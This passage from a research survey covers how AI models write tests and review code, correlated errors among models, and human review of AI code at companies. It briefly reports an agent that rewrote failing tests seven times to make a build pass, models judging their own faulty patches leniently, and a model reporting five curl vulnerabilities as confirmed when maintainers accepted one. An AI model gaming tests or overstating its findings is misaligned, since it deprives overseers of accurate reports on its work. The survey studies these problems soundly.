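Hiding the code prevents the model from copying the code's output into its tests, but the model still has to work out the correct output itself. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, studied this problem with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that wrote five tests per task from the specification alone. Its test inputs could have exposed 24% of the faulty programs if every expected output had been right, but the tests that were correct exposed 12%.

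Liang and colleagues then trained the model. This raised the share of correct tests from 29% to 43%, but the share of faulty programs detected rose only from 12% to 14%. When they rewarded the model only for producing valid, correct tests, it chose inputs that could expose fewer faults. A model can thus improve its accuracy by writing easier tests, so the share of correct tests is a poor measure of the tests' usefulness.

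### Coverage and the faults that tests find

Developers had the same problem with test generators before language models. EvoSuite, a tool for Java, searches for inputs that cover as many of a program's branches as possible. It has no specification, so it records the program's current output as the expected value, and a person has to correct any value that is wrong.

Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2015), in *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*, ran two controlled experiments with 97 people. Most participants in the first experiment came from a university. Participants tested small Java classes, each with five planted faults, either by hand or with the help of the test generator EvoSuite. The tool increased coverage by up to 300%, but people did not find measurably more faults. Those with the tool seemed to spend most of their time analysing what it produced.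 The recorded values evidently gave them no advantage, although Fraser and colleagues had expected people to use these values as a guide to the correct ones.

Unlike EvoSuite, a language model can guess from names and comments what the code should do, so coverage might be a better sign of error detection for tests that a model writes. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, who also described the Commons Lang defect, examined this in a second study, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), using 101,123 tests from 11 models.

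When the models wrote their tests from correct code, models whose tests had higher branch coverage also tended to detect more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across models. Among test suites from a single model, the correlation was usually below 0.2. When the models wrote their tests from faulty code, both correlations were weak.

Coverage can therefore help a company choose a model for regression testing, which checks that later changes do not break working code. It is much less useful for judging a particular set of tests, and almost useless for predicting whether tests written from new code will expose a defect already in that code.

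### Real bugs and stronger models

The study with the Commons Lang example used bugs from 17 real Java projects. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models released up to 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, on 318 faulty functions. They asked each model for tests twice, once with the faulty code and once with the corrected version.

| What the model received | Tests that copied the defect | Tests that exposed the defect |
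|---|---|---|
| The corrected code | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| The faulty code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| The faulty code and a description written from it | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Only the description written from the faulty code | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Neither the code nor a description | 1.6% | 2.5% |

The first row is not an option in practice, because nobody has the corrected code while they are still looking for the bug. But it helps show the effect of the faulty code, since a model given that code instead produced only about a third as many tests that exposed the defect.

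More capable models, which wrote more bug-exposing tests from correct code, were no safer, because they also wrote more defect-copying tests from faulty code (correlation 0.90). Part of this correlation arises because some models write more tests of every kind, but the correlation between the percentages was still 0.72. A model that understands code well is presumably also better at working out what faulty code returns.

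As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues had the model describe in words what the function should do, then write tests from the description without the code. This raised the number of functions with at least one bug-exposing test from 45 to 73 out of 318. When the model first had to look for mistakes in the code and describe a corrected version, the number rose to 87. When the model was told to look for mistakes but could still see the code while writing the tests, the number was only 54. As in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the benefit depended on removing the code.

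A description written from faulty code can repeat the fault. In a manual check, 15% of one model's descriptions and 21% of another's still contained the original bug. Asking the model to look for mistakes also made it invent some requirements, and the share of tests that failed on both versions of the code rose from 16% to 18%.

Letting the models revise tests that failed to run helped less when they had the faulty code. After three rounds, they had added an average of 32 tests that copied a defect and 18 that exposed one, compared with 18 and 36 when they had only the description. An agent can also make a failing test pass by changing the test instead of the code. In *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, Zilberfeld (2026) reports that his agent declared tests wrong and rewrote them seven times in one build.

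Huang, Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect on 41 problems from real Python projects, in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024). Models detected 13.5% of the bugs when they wrote tests from correct code and 7.1% when they wrote them from incorrect code. Huang and colleagues also found that incorrect code misled models less when they had written it themselves. This doesn't contradict the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, because a model's own code may mislead it less than other code does and still lead to much worse tests than seeing no code at all.

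*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports a much more favourable result for AI-written tests, but it covers regression testing at the time of a bug fix, when somebody already knows about the bug. Tests by a model that had relevant context from the project detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. The comparison probably also understates how well human-written tests detect bugs in general, because the bugs recorded in a project's history have often got past the tests that existed at the time.

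Agents that work on a whole repository may gain little from writing their own tests. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed how six models handled 500 real issues from open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74% of the issues and wrote test files for 84%, while GPT-5.2 solved 72% and wrote test files for only 2%.

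Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage new test files, because comparing two models can't show what the tests contributed. The number of issues solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The agents did not always comply, which would make any real effect look smaller. They could also run the projects' existing tests. In the test files the agents wrote, statements that print a value outnumbered those that check one, so the agents may have used the files more to see what the code was doing than to decide whether it was right.

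### What the fresh session works from

A session that writes tests without seeing the code depends entirely on its description of the task. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) varied that description. They wrote eight short tickets for small functions, such as one that splits a sum of money, and left at least one special case out of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs from the tickets, 30 of which were faulty. Sonnet then wrote tests without seeing the code.

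| What the tester received | Faulty programs detected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The ticket | 0 |
| The ticket, with instructions to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The ticket, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The ticket, with instructions to test invalid input and edge cases | 18 |
| The ticket and the full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The ticket and the full specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

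The first row shows that a fresh session can achieve little when it starts from the same incomplete request as the code. This seems to conflict with Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that MBPP task descriptions still led to better tests than the code did, even after they were made vaguer. The results probably differ because the vaguer descriptions still contained most of the information about the task, whereas the tickets left out the rule that the program broke.

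The full specification gave the tester information that the model writing the code never had. The experiment therefore measures the value of knowing the requirements as much as the value of a separate tester. Haeri and Ghelichi also wrote both the tickets and the specifications, so they could have chosen special cases that suited their method. To address this, they added six tasks whose special cases came from published standards, such as the ISBN standard. On these tasks, tests written from the specification detected every faulty program, while tests written from the ticket with the instruction about edge cases detected 32%.

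Tests based on the ticket were no better at detecting errors when a stronger model wrote both the code and the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fewer faulty programs than the smaller models, 11 out of 24, but its ticket-based tests detected only two of them, even with the instruction about edge cases. Haiku's detected 11 of 15. These numbers are small, and such tests did better with models from other companies, detecting 16 of 18 faulty programs with GPT-5.3-codex and 20 of 24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

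The specification also prevented false alarms on three tasks with less obvious rules. Tests written from the ticket with the instruction about edge cases rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the specification never did. For example, one function converted a positive number into the name of a spreadsheet column. The tester tried zero and assumed that the function should report an error, which the specification did not require. An agent that relied on such a test would change code that was already correct.

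The eight tasks whose difficulty lay in the algorithm gave no evidence either way, because the models made no mistakes in 45 programs. The method also depends on a complete specification. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input, detection fell from 30 programs to 6. Letting a model write the missing rules from the ticket restored only part of the benefit, because the model mostly repeated the ticket.

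## Experiments on whether different AI models make different errors

When a specification is incomplete, a second model from another company may make the same mistakes as the first. In a repeat of the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI-written programs, Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of faulty programs by different coding agents. In 87 of the pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the faulty programs had the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

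All of those programs implemented one specification, so the result could be specific to that one. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 224 programming contest problems. Twelve models each wrote five programs per problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, under three prompting styles: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

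### Counting shared failures

Suppose one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and another fails Fⱼ. If the failures are unrelated, the expected number of shared failures is:

Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T

With 100 tests and ten failures each, chance predicts one shared failure. If the programs actually share six, the excess is five. To judge whether that is a lot, Nogueira and colleagues divide it by the standard deviation:

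√[Fᵢ Fⱼ (T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T² (T − 1))]

This value is about 0.90 here, so the result is about 5.5 standard deviations above chance. A negative score would mean that the programs tend to fail on different tests. The formula accounts for how many tests each program fails, so two bad programs don't score highly just because they fail often.

The average pair scored 2.04 on ordinary tests, and about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average was 3.39. That increase is partly due to the formula, because two programs that fail exactly the same tests score √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. This is 3 for the ten ordinary tests per problem and about 4.4 for the 20 or so edge cases. The measure also treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the overlap comes from tests that are difficult for every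 model.

### What a vote gains

Nogueira and colleagues then let groups of programs vote on each test. They counted a program or group as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The 0.88 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other data, in which only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test. It may exclude the edge cases or weight the problems differently.

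The researchers also calculated how reliable each group would have been if its programs had failed independently. The table gives the vote's actual gain in reliability as a share of the gain it would have achieved with independent failures.

| Programs in the group | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
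| Same prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Groups that mixed models, languages or prompting styles all achieved 0.44. Changing the model helped most, changing the language helped a little, and asking the same model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

A mixed group still isn't always the best choice. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. A team that can identify its best model may do better using only that model. The twelve models did not include the largest systems of their time, so the exact figures will have changed. Contest problems also have precise specifications, and programs written from vaguer requests would probably share more mistakes.

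### Different failures with one cause

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. In one problem, a program had to work out which values in a grid were connected. Most of the 34 faulty programs had the same fault, which was that they relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged. Small differences between the programs determined which tests exposed the fault, so the errors looked more diverse than they were, with 16 different patterns of failure among the 34 programs.

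Other faults produced identical failures. In one group of 254 programs that ran out of time on large inputs, 209 came from four models, and the strongest models never made this mistake.

The correlation score misses some of the overlap in cases like the grid problem because it compares which tests the programs fail, not why they fail. The reasons are more important for review, since a reviewer who understands that the arrangement matters could reject all 34 programs, while one who shares the misconception might accept them all.

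### From voting to reviewing

Voting among programs is only an indirect guide to reviewing, because a model that votes has to avoid the mistake in its own program, while a reviewer only has to notice it in another program. A second model might also use "greater than" by mistake when writing the web shop's discount, but it might see the problem at once if it were shown that condition next to a specification that says "€100 or more".

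Experiments on code review have to measure two problems. Faulty code can mislead the model reviewing it, as it does when a model writes tests with the code in view. A reviewer can also object to correct code and cause a new defect.

### Reviewing in the conversation that produced the code

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write patches for real software issues and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. When the models rated patches in a new conversation, a correct patch had a 99% chance of being rated higher than a faulty one. This fell to 92% when they were asked to rate a patch after writing it in the same conversation, and to 89% when they wrote and rated it in a single reply. The ratings of faulty patches rose most.

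When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5 in the same formats, the figure stayed at 99%, so the format alone doesn't explain the drop. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. More reasoning did not consistently help. In one experiment with insecure code, models were five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as their own earlier output.

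*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern outside programming. Models corrected an error when it came from an outside source but often missed the same error in their own output. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could evidently recognise many of the errors they had missed.

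So a model judges its own faulty code more leniently than another model's within the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues suggest moving the code to a new conversation, which doesn't require a second model.

### A new session or a different model

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by another model on 116 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, each wrote a program for every problem. Each model then reviewed both sets of programs without running them and submitted a final version.

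| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude | None | – | – | 91.4% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own wrong programs, so a model can correct some of its own mistakes. Claude fixed five more of them. Each reviewer fixed three of Claude's ten wrong programs, which gives no evidence that a different model catches more errors, although ten programs is a very small sample.

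The two reviewers of Claude's programs differed mainly in how many correct programs they broke. GPT-5.5 broke 13 and Claude broke three, so Claude's code was better after self-review than after review by GPT-5.5. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a review helps most when the reviewer is stronger than the writer. With only one pair of models, they could not separate that from the effect of using a different model.

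The experiment's design probably exaggerates the damage. The reviewer had to submit a complete program, so every mistaken change took effect, whereas a developer can ignore a review comment. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models frequently judge correct code faulty.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models review ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude had written all of the material and reviewed it in new sessions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error.

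On code, Claude scored 40.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with the same prompt and 37.2% when it also saw the original request. GPT-5.4 did better on the tutorials, scoring about 41% to Claude's 24.5%. Song suggests that Claude's knowledge of how it writes programs may have helped it with the code. Planting the errors itself could also have helped Claude. Song did not test the differences between types of text for significance.

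Pairs of reviews favour mixing models more clearly:

- Two Claude reviews found 64 of the 150 errors.
- One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85.
- Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors for which Song had complete data, and the mixed pair found 82 of those.

The last difference was not significant, so much of the gain over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer overall, not from it being a different model.

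The measure that Nogueira and colleagues used for programs also applies to these reviews. In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so about 54 shared misses would be expected by chance. They shared 65, about 3.8 standard deviations more. The two models overlooked many of the same errors, but together they found far more than either did alone.

Song's data are weak in several ways. No raw output survives for the Claude reviews. The three Claude rounds found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison above uses the best round. A program matched findings to errors and could give credit to a finding that identified the right line but explained the error incorrectly. Still, every mixed pair of rounds found more errors than any pair of Claude rounds.

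People and AI models also tend to miss the same bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on known bugs, half of which people had caught before the code was merged into the project. The best model, Claude Opus 5, missed 20% of the bugs that people had caught and 36% of those that people had missed. People and the model together caught 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the model alone. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 86%.

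### Does a model favour its own style?

A model might also judge code less strictly in a new session because it recognises its own style. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) found little sign of this recognition. When five models were shown a single program and asked whether it was their own, their accuracy ranged from 49% to 58% after adjusting for how readily each said yes, compared with 50% for guessing. When choosing between two programs, most of the models tended to claim the longer and better documented one.

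Barkhordar and Thapa then had models judge which of two programs was better without telling them who wrote each one. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured its own programs. The preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and type labels, renamed the variables and standardised the layout. A team could do the same before a review, though this would also remove comments that might help the reviewer.

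*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model compared with a much weaker one may prefer its own answers because they are better. An experiment can therefore show favouritism only if the researchers know which answer is right.

AI reviewers on GitHub don't look especially lenient toward their own product's code either. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 AI-written pull requests with at least one AI review, including 208,145 that the same product had both written and reviewed. Three of the four products compared left 58 to 65% more comments, on average, on their own code than on other products' code. A few heavily criticised pull requests account for most of this difference, and the products may have received different kinds of work. The researchers also had no record of which comments identified real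 defects. Since two products can run on the same model, the data can't show whether a different model makes a better reviewer.

### Do stronger models share more errors?

As models improve, they make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

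Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found correlated errors in newer models that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. At a correlation of 0.56, three judges provide about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent ones. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since the correlation between frontier models was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

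These judges compared responses to prompts, and some of the reference answers may be wrong. Judges that chose correctly in those cases would appear to share an error. With an error rate of only 8%, a few such cases could noticeably raise the correlation.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had less correlated failures, which seems to contradict this trend. They probably got this result because most of the other models in their study were weak. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small ones. A strong model's failures can therefore overlap little with those of weak models but a lot with those of other strong models.

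Correlations between pairs also don't show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three checkers each miss two of four defects, and every pair shares exactly one miss. All three could miss the same defect, or every defect could be caught by at least one of them, and the pairwise correlations would be zero in both cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examined this problem across 67 models. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 5.2% of the questions, more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations, although that was only 17 questions. On coding tasks, the models all failed on 7.9% of the tasks. No method that chooses among their answers could have solved those tasks. A reviewer might still have helped, since it can point out a fault without having a correct program of its own.

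Adding weaker models makes a group more diverse but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small ones, the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% when only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 voted. In a code review, a weak model can't outvote a strong one, but it helps only if it finds errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer in Song's experiment, had less overlap with Claude than GPT-5.4 did, but it found only 20% of the planted errors, while GPT-5.4 found 38%.

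## How well people check AI-written code: experiments and company data

AI reviewers often overlook the same errors, so a person who reads the code may still catch some that all of them miss. But there is now a great deal of code to read. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports the main figures from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

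The filing does not define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives figures for merged code, meaning code that has passed the company's approval process. Claude wrote more than 80% of it in May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

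Suppose an engineer spent an hour a day in 2024 reading a colleague's code. At the same pace, reading eight times as much would fill a working day, and 45 times as much would take 45 hours. Some of the new code probably needs little attention, but engineers with this much to read must either read less closely or leave part of the review to a model. According to the filing, Claude already helps review code as well as write it.

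Anthropic is an extreme case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations that work on AI and found traces of AI-written code in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. That is a minimum, because people can use AI without leaving a trace. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

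*The end of manual code review?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kirill Skrygan, chief executive of the programming-tool company JetBrains, expects manual code review to disappear almost everywhere within two years. He thinks agents that run on different models will check each other's work, while people write the rules the agents must follow. Some JetBrains teams already work in a similar way, and the company has a commercial interest in the change. In the web shop, such a rule might state who gets the discount, but it would expose the wrong boundary only if its writer had read the specification correctly.

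In a survey of 500 engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev and the software company Harness, 57% said they required a person to review every line of AI-generated code, and 29% reported spending more time on review than before. The requirement doesn't show how carefully reviewers check the code.

### Developers checking code they asked for

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced developers working on real issues in open-source projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code. All the developers said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In screen recordings of 44 issues, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning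 up AI output.

These developers appear to have checked the code carefully, but the trial mainly measured working time, so its figures reflect the effort spent on checking and don't show how many defects got through. The tools also dated from early 2025. A developer can read every line of a short suggestion more easily than every line of a finished feature from an agent.

Some errors disappear before anybody reviews the code. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined transcripts of the sessions in which Claude wrote an entire codebase. On 15 of the 105 occasions when Claude produced code, it introduced an error that was gone by the commit, when a change enters the project's history. Eight of these errors were in the tests and four were in the code. In the other three cases, the code was right but the tests were out of date.

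So the loop of writing, testing and fixing catches mistakes even when one model does all three. But the count includes only errors that came to light, so it leaves out any misreading that Claude repeated in its tests.

The code's reviewer may be the person who wrote the prompt or someone new to the change. If the web shop's programmer reviews the code, she does so with the same misreading, but she also knows why the shop wants the discount. She may be more critical of the agent's code than of her own, since people in Trouche and colleagues' experiments were stricter with arguments they thought were someone else's.

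Research by JetBrains and Lund University, which Stokel-Walker also describes, suggests that reviewers new to an AI-generated change lack the background they would normally have about a human colleague's work. A reviewer can ask a colleague why she wrote "greater than", but someone who prompted an AI for the code may never have noticed the sign. *Trust-calibrated code review* (2026), a JetBrains-supported design study with 17 practitioners, notes that nobody has yet validated a complete workflow for reviewing agents' changes across several files.

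*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their code and their sense of owning it. It also cites a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, in which developers had no more trouble extending other people's code when it had been written with AI than when it had not. That is mildly reassuring about developers new to a codebase, although a person can extend a program successfully without noticing its defects.

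Neither Becker and colleagues' trial nor Borg and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of having written the prompt. To do that, researchers would need to give the person who wrote the prompt and an equally experienced colleague the same faulty code, specification and amount of time. Their experience has to match because, according to another study that He and colleagues cite, the ability to evaluate and debug AI output is found mainly among experienced developers. The code should contain some defects that come from the prompt and others that are the agent's own mistakes, because the person who wrote the prompt is probably at little disadvantage in finding the agent's mistakes.

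### Twice as many changes and fewer comments

In their own study, He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The company reached this target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

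| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

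AI probably accounts for only part of the increase in output. He et al. compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with their colleagues' output in the same month, and attributed roughly a 1.5-fold rise to AI.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many on average. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers were probably reading less closely, although some of these approvals may have come from people who read the code and found nothing wrong.

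The percentages understate the increase in code that no other person reviewed, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 by April 2026. The number without review by another person therefore rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

The decline in human review affected the whole company's code, and reviewers did not treat AI-written code more lightly than the rest. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

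The pattern is less uniform in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, a rate that hardly changed after early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few people who submit a lot of AI-written code probably cause most of the gap.

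The paper calls some contributors "fleet operators", apparently because they run many agents at once. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of this group's pull requests. The rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so some of these contributors evidently worked without much review even then.

### Why reversals undercount defects

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed a change, restoring the earlier code, did not rise. It might have risen if weaker review had let many more defects through. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out lasting harm.

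A defect leads to a reversal only if somebody notices it and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. To fix the wrong boundary in the web shop's discount feature, the programmer would change one sign and release the correction rather than reverse the entire feature. Reversing a faulty change may also be impractical if other code already depends on it. Defects that cause no visible failure for a year do not appear in the figures.

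The share also hides growth in the number of reversals. If 20 of 1,000 pull requests are reversals one year and 62 of 3,100 are the next, the share is 2% both times, but the number of reversals has roughly tripled. At the real company, reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 at the level of AI use in April 2026, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

Pull requests with the AI label were less likely than others to be reversals of earlier work, perhaps only because developers seldom use AI to reverse a change. The result doesn't measure how often AI-labeled pull requests later had to be reversed, so it doesn't show that they were more reliable.

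More worryingly, pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6 times per developer, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. They also identified fixes partly by their titles, which AI tools word more uniformly than people do, so some of the rise may come from better labelling.

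They then checked what pull request authors did in the one or two weeks after merging AI-written code. These developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is weak evidence, since a colleague may have fixed any defect or nobody may have found it yet.

### More code than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If both figures apply to the same projects, each release now involves about twice as much coding activity as before. Teams without testers rely on tracing customers' complaints to particular changes, which would then be harder.

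The gap could mean that checking has become the bottleneck, in which case the checks may be working as they should. It could also mean that much of the extra code is of little use. Neither figure measures defects.

A survey for the debugging company Undo addresses defects directly. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey and that Undo sells AI tools for finding the causes of failures. Coleman Parkes questioned 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026, all at large American and British companies with complex, critical software.

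Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI code causes real world production outages* that 81% of the leaders surveyed said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, and 79% said releases came no faster than before AI. The leaders also reported that 35% of AI-generated code reached users before their engineers fully understood it, and that engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.

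Undo, the survey's sponsor, benefits if companies worry about debugging, but a bigger problem is that the survey's figures don't show whether AI-written code is worse. At a company where AI writes most of the code, most incidents will involve AI-written code even if it is as good as human-written code. Large companies had outages before AI, and programmers spent many hours debugging, so the figures on incidents and debugging time both need earlier ones for comparison. The 81% also covers incidents of every kind, whether or not someone independent had checked the code.

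The 35% figure is more relevant to independent checking, although it is a managers' estimate. It is hard to reconcile with a policy of reviewing every line, unless reviewers are approving code they don't fully understand. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company suggest this can happen.

### Checks that nobody ran before

Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), the creator of the Redis database, argues in *A new era for software testing* that AI agents can also do testing that most projects used to skip. Automated tests tend to cover small parts of a program, so somebody still has to try the whole system by hand before a release, and there is often no time to do it.

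Sanfilippo writes a text file that tells an agent to act as a tester. The agent first reads the changes since the last release and works out what they could affect, then goes through a list of tasks with those risks in mind. When testing a program that runs language models, the agent checks that the program can split the work between two computers and that the new release is no slower than the old one. For a new Redis feature, he had an agent build a large application, set up realistic servers and simulate days of use by many people.

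Unlike a model rereading its own code, the agent runs the complete system, so it can detect timing or configuration problems that a reader would miss. In the speed test, the old release provides the expected result, so neither the agent nor the programmer has to supply it. A new feature has no old release to compare with, so the web shop's agent could place a thousand simulated orders and still accept €100 as the right price for a €100 basket.

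Sanfilippo's list of tasks may also reflect positive test bias, and he doesn't say how many defects his agents found. He claims only that AI testing may partly make up for the lower quality of code that people produce quickly with AI. For many projects, the fair comparison is with no manual testing at all, and an agent could improve on that without being as good as a professional tester.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that a tool Meta used in 2024 measurably improved only 11.5% of the groups of tests it worked on, yet 73% of the accepted recommendations reached production. Neither figure counts faults. The first is a share of test groups and the second a share of accepted recommendations, so the difference between them doesn't support the review's inference that the tests were poor at finding faults.

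AI can also audit code that has been in use for years. *Vibe Coding* concludes that the best AI systems are now better at finding bugs than earlier automated methods. It also describes a disappointing case from May 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The model reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but the maintainers accepted only one after review. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, thought the excitement about the model was mostly marketing.

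One real vulnerability in a program as widely used as curl is still worth finding, although the maintainers had to spend time investigating all five reports. A single audit in May is little evidence about later models. Audits of old code also have an advantage over reviews of new AI-written code, because people wrote most of the old code and the model is therefore a different kind of checker from the author. A model that finds flaws in curl may do less well on code from its own family of models.

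None of the company data above compares AI-assisted teams that have separate testers with those that don't. He and colleagues studied a company whose developers started using AI at different times, so they could compare each developer's output before and after. To measure the effect of testers, a company could also add them to its teams at different times, then track how many defects users report and how serious they are. For a fair comparison, the teams without testers would need the same number of extra hours to test their own code with agents.

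## How much independence safety standards require

Safety standards for software in aircraft, trains, cars and industrial control systems list checks that the software's author may not do alone, so the makers of these products have less choice about using separate testers than the owner of a web shop does. All these standards require more separation as the possible harm grows, but they differ in who has to be separate from whom.

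### From minor faults to catastrophic ones

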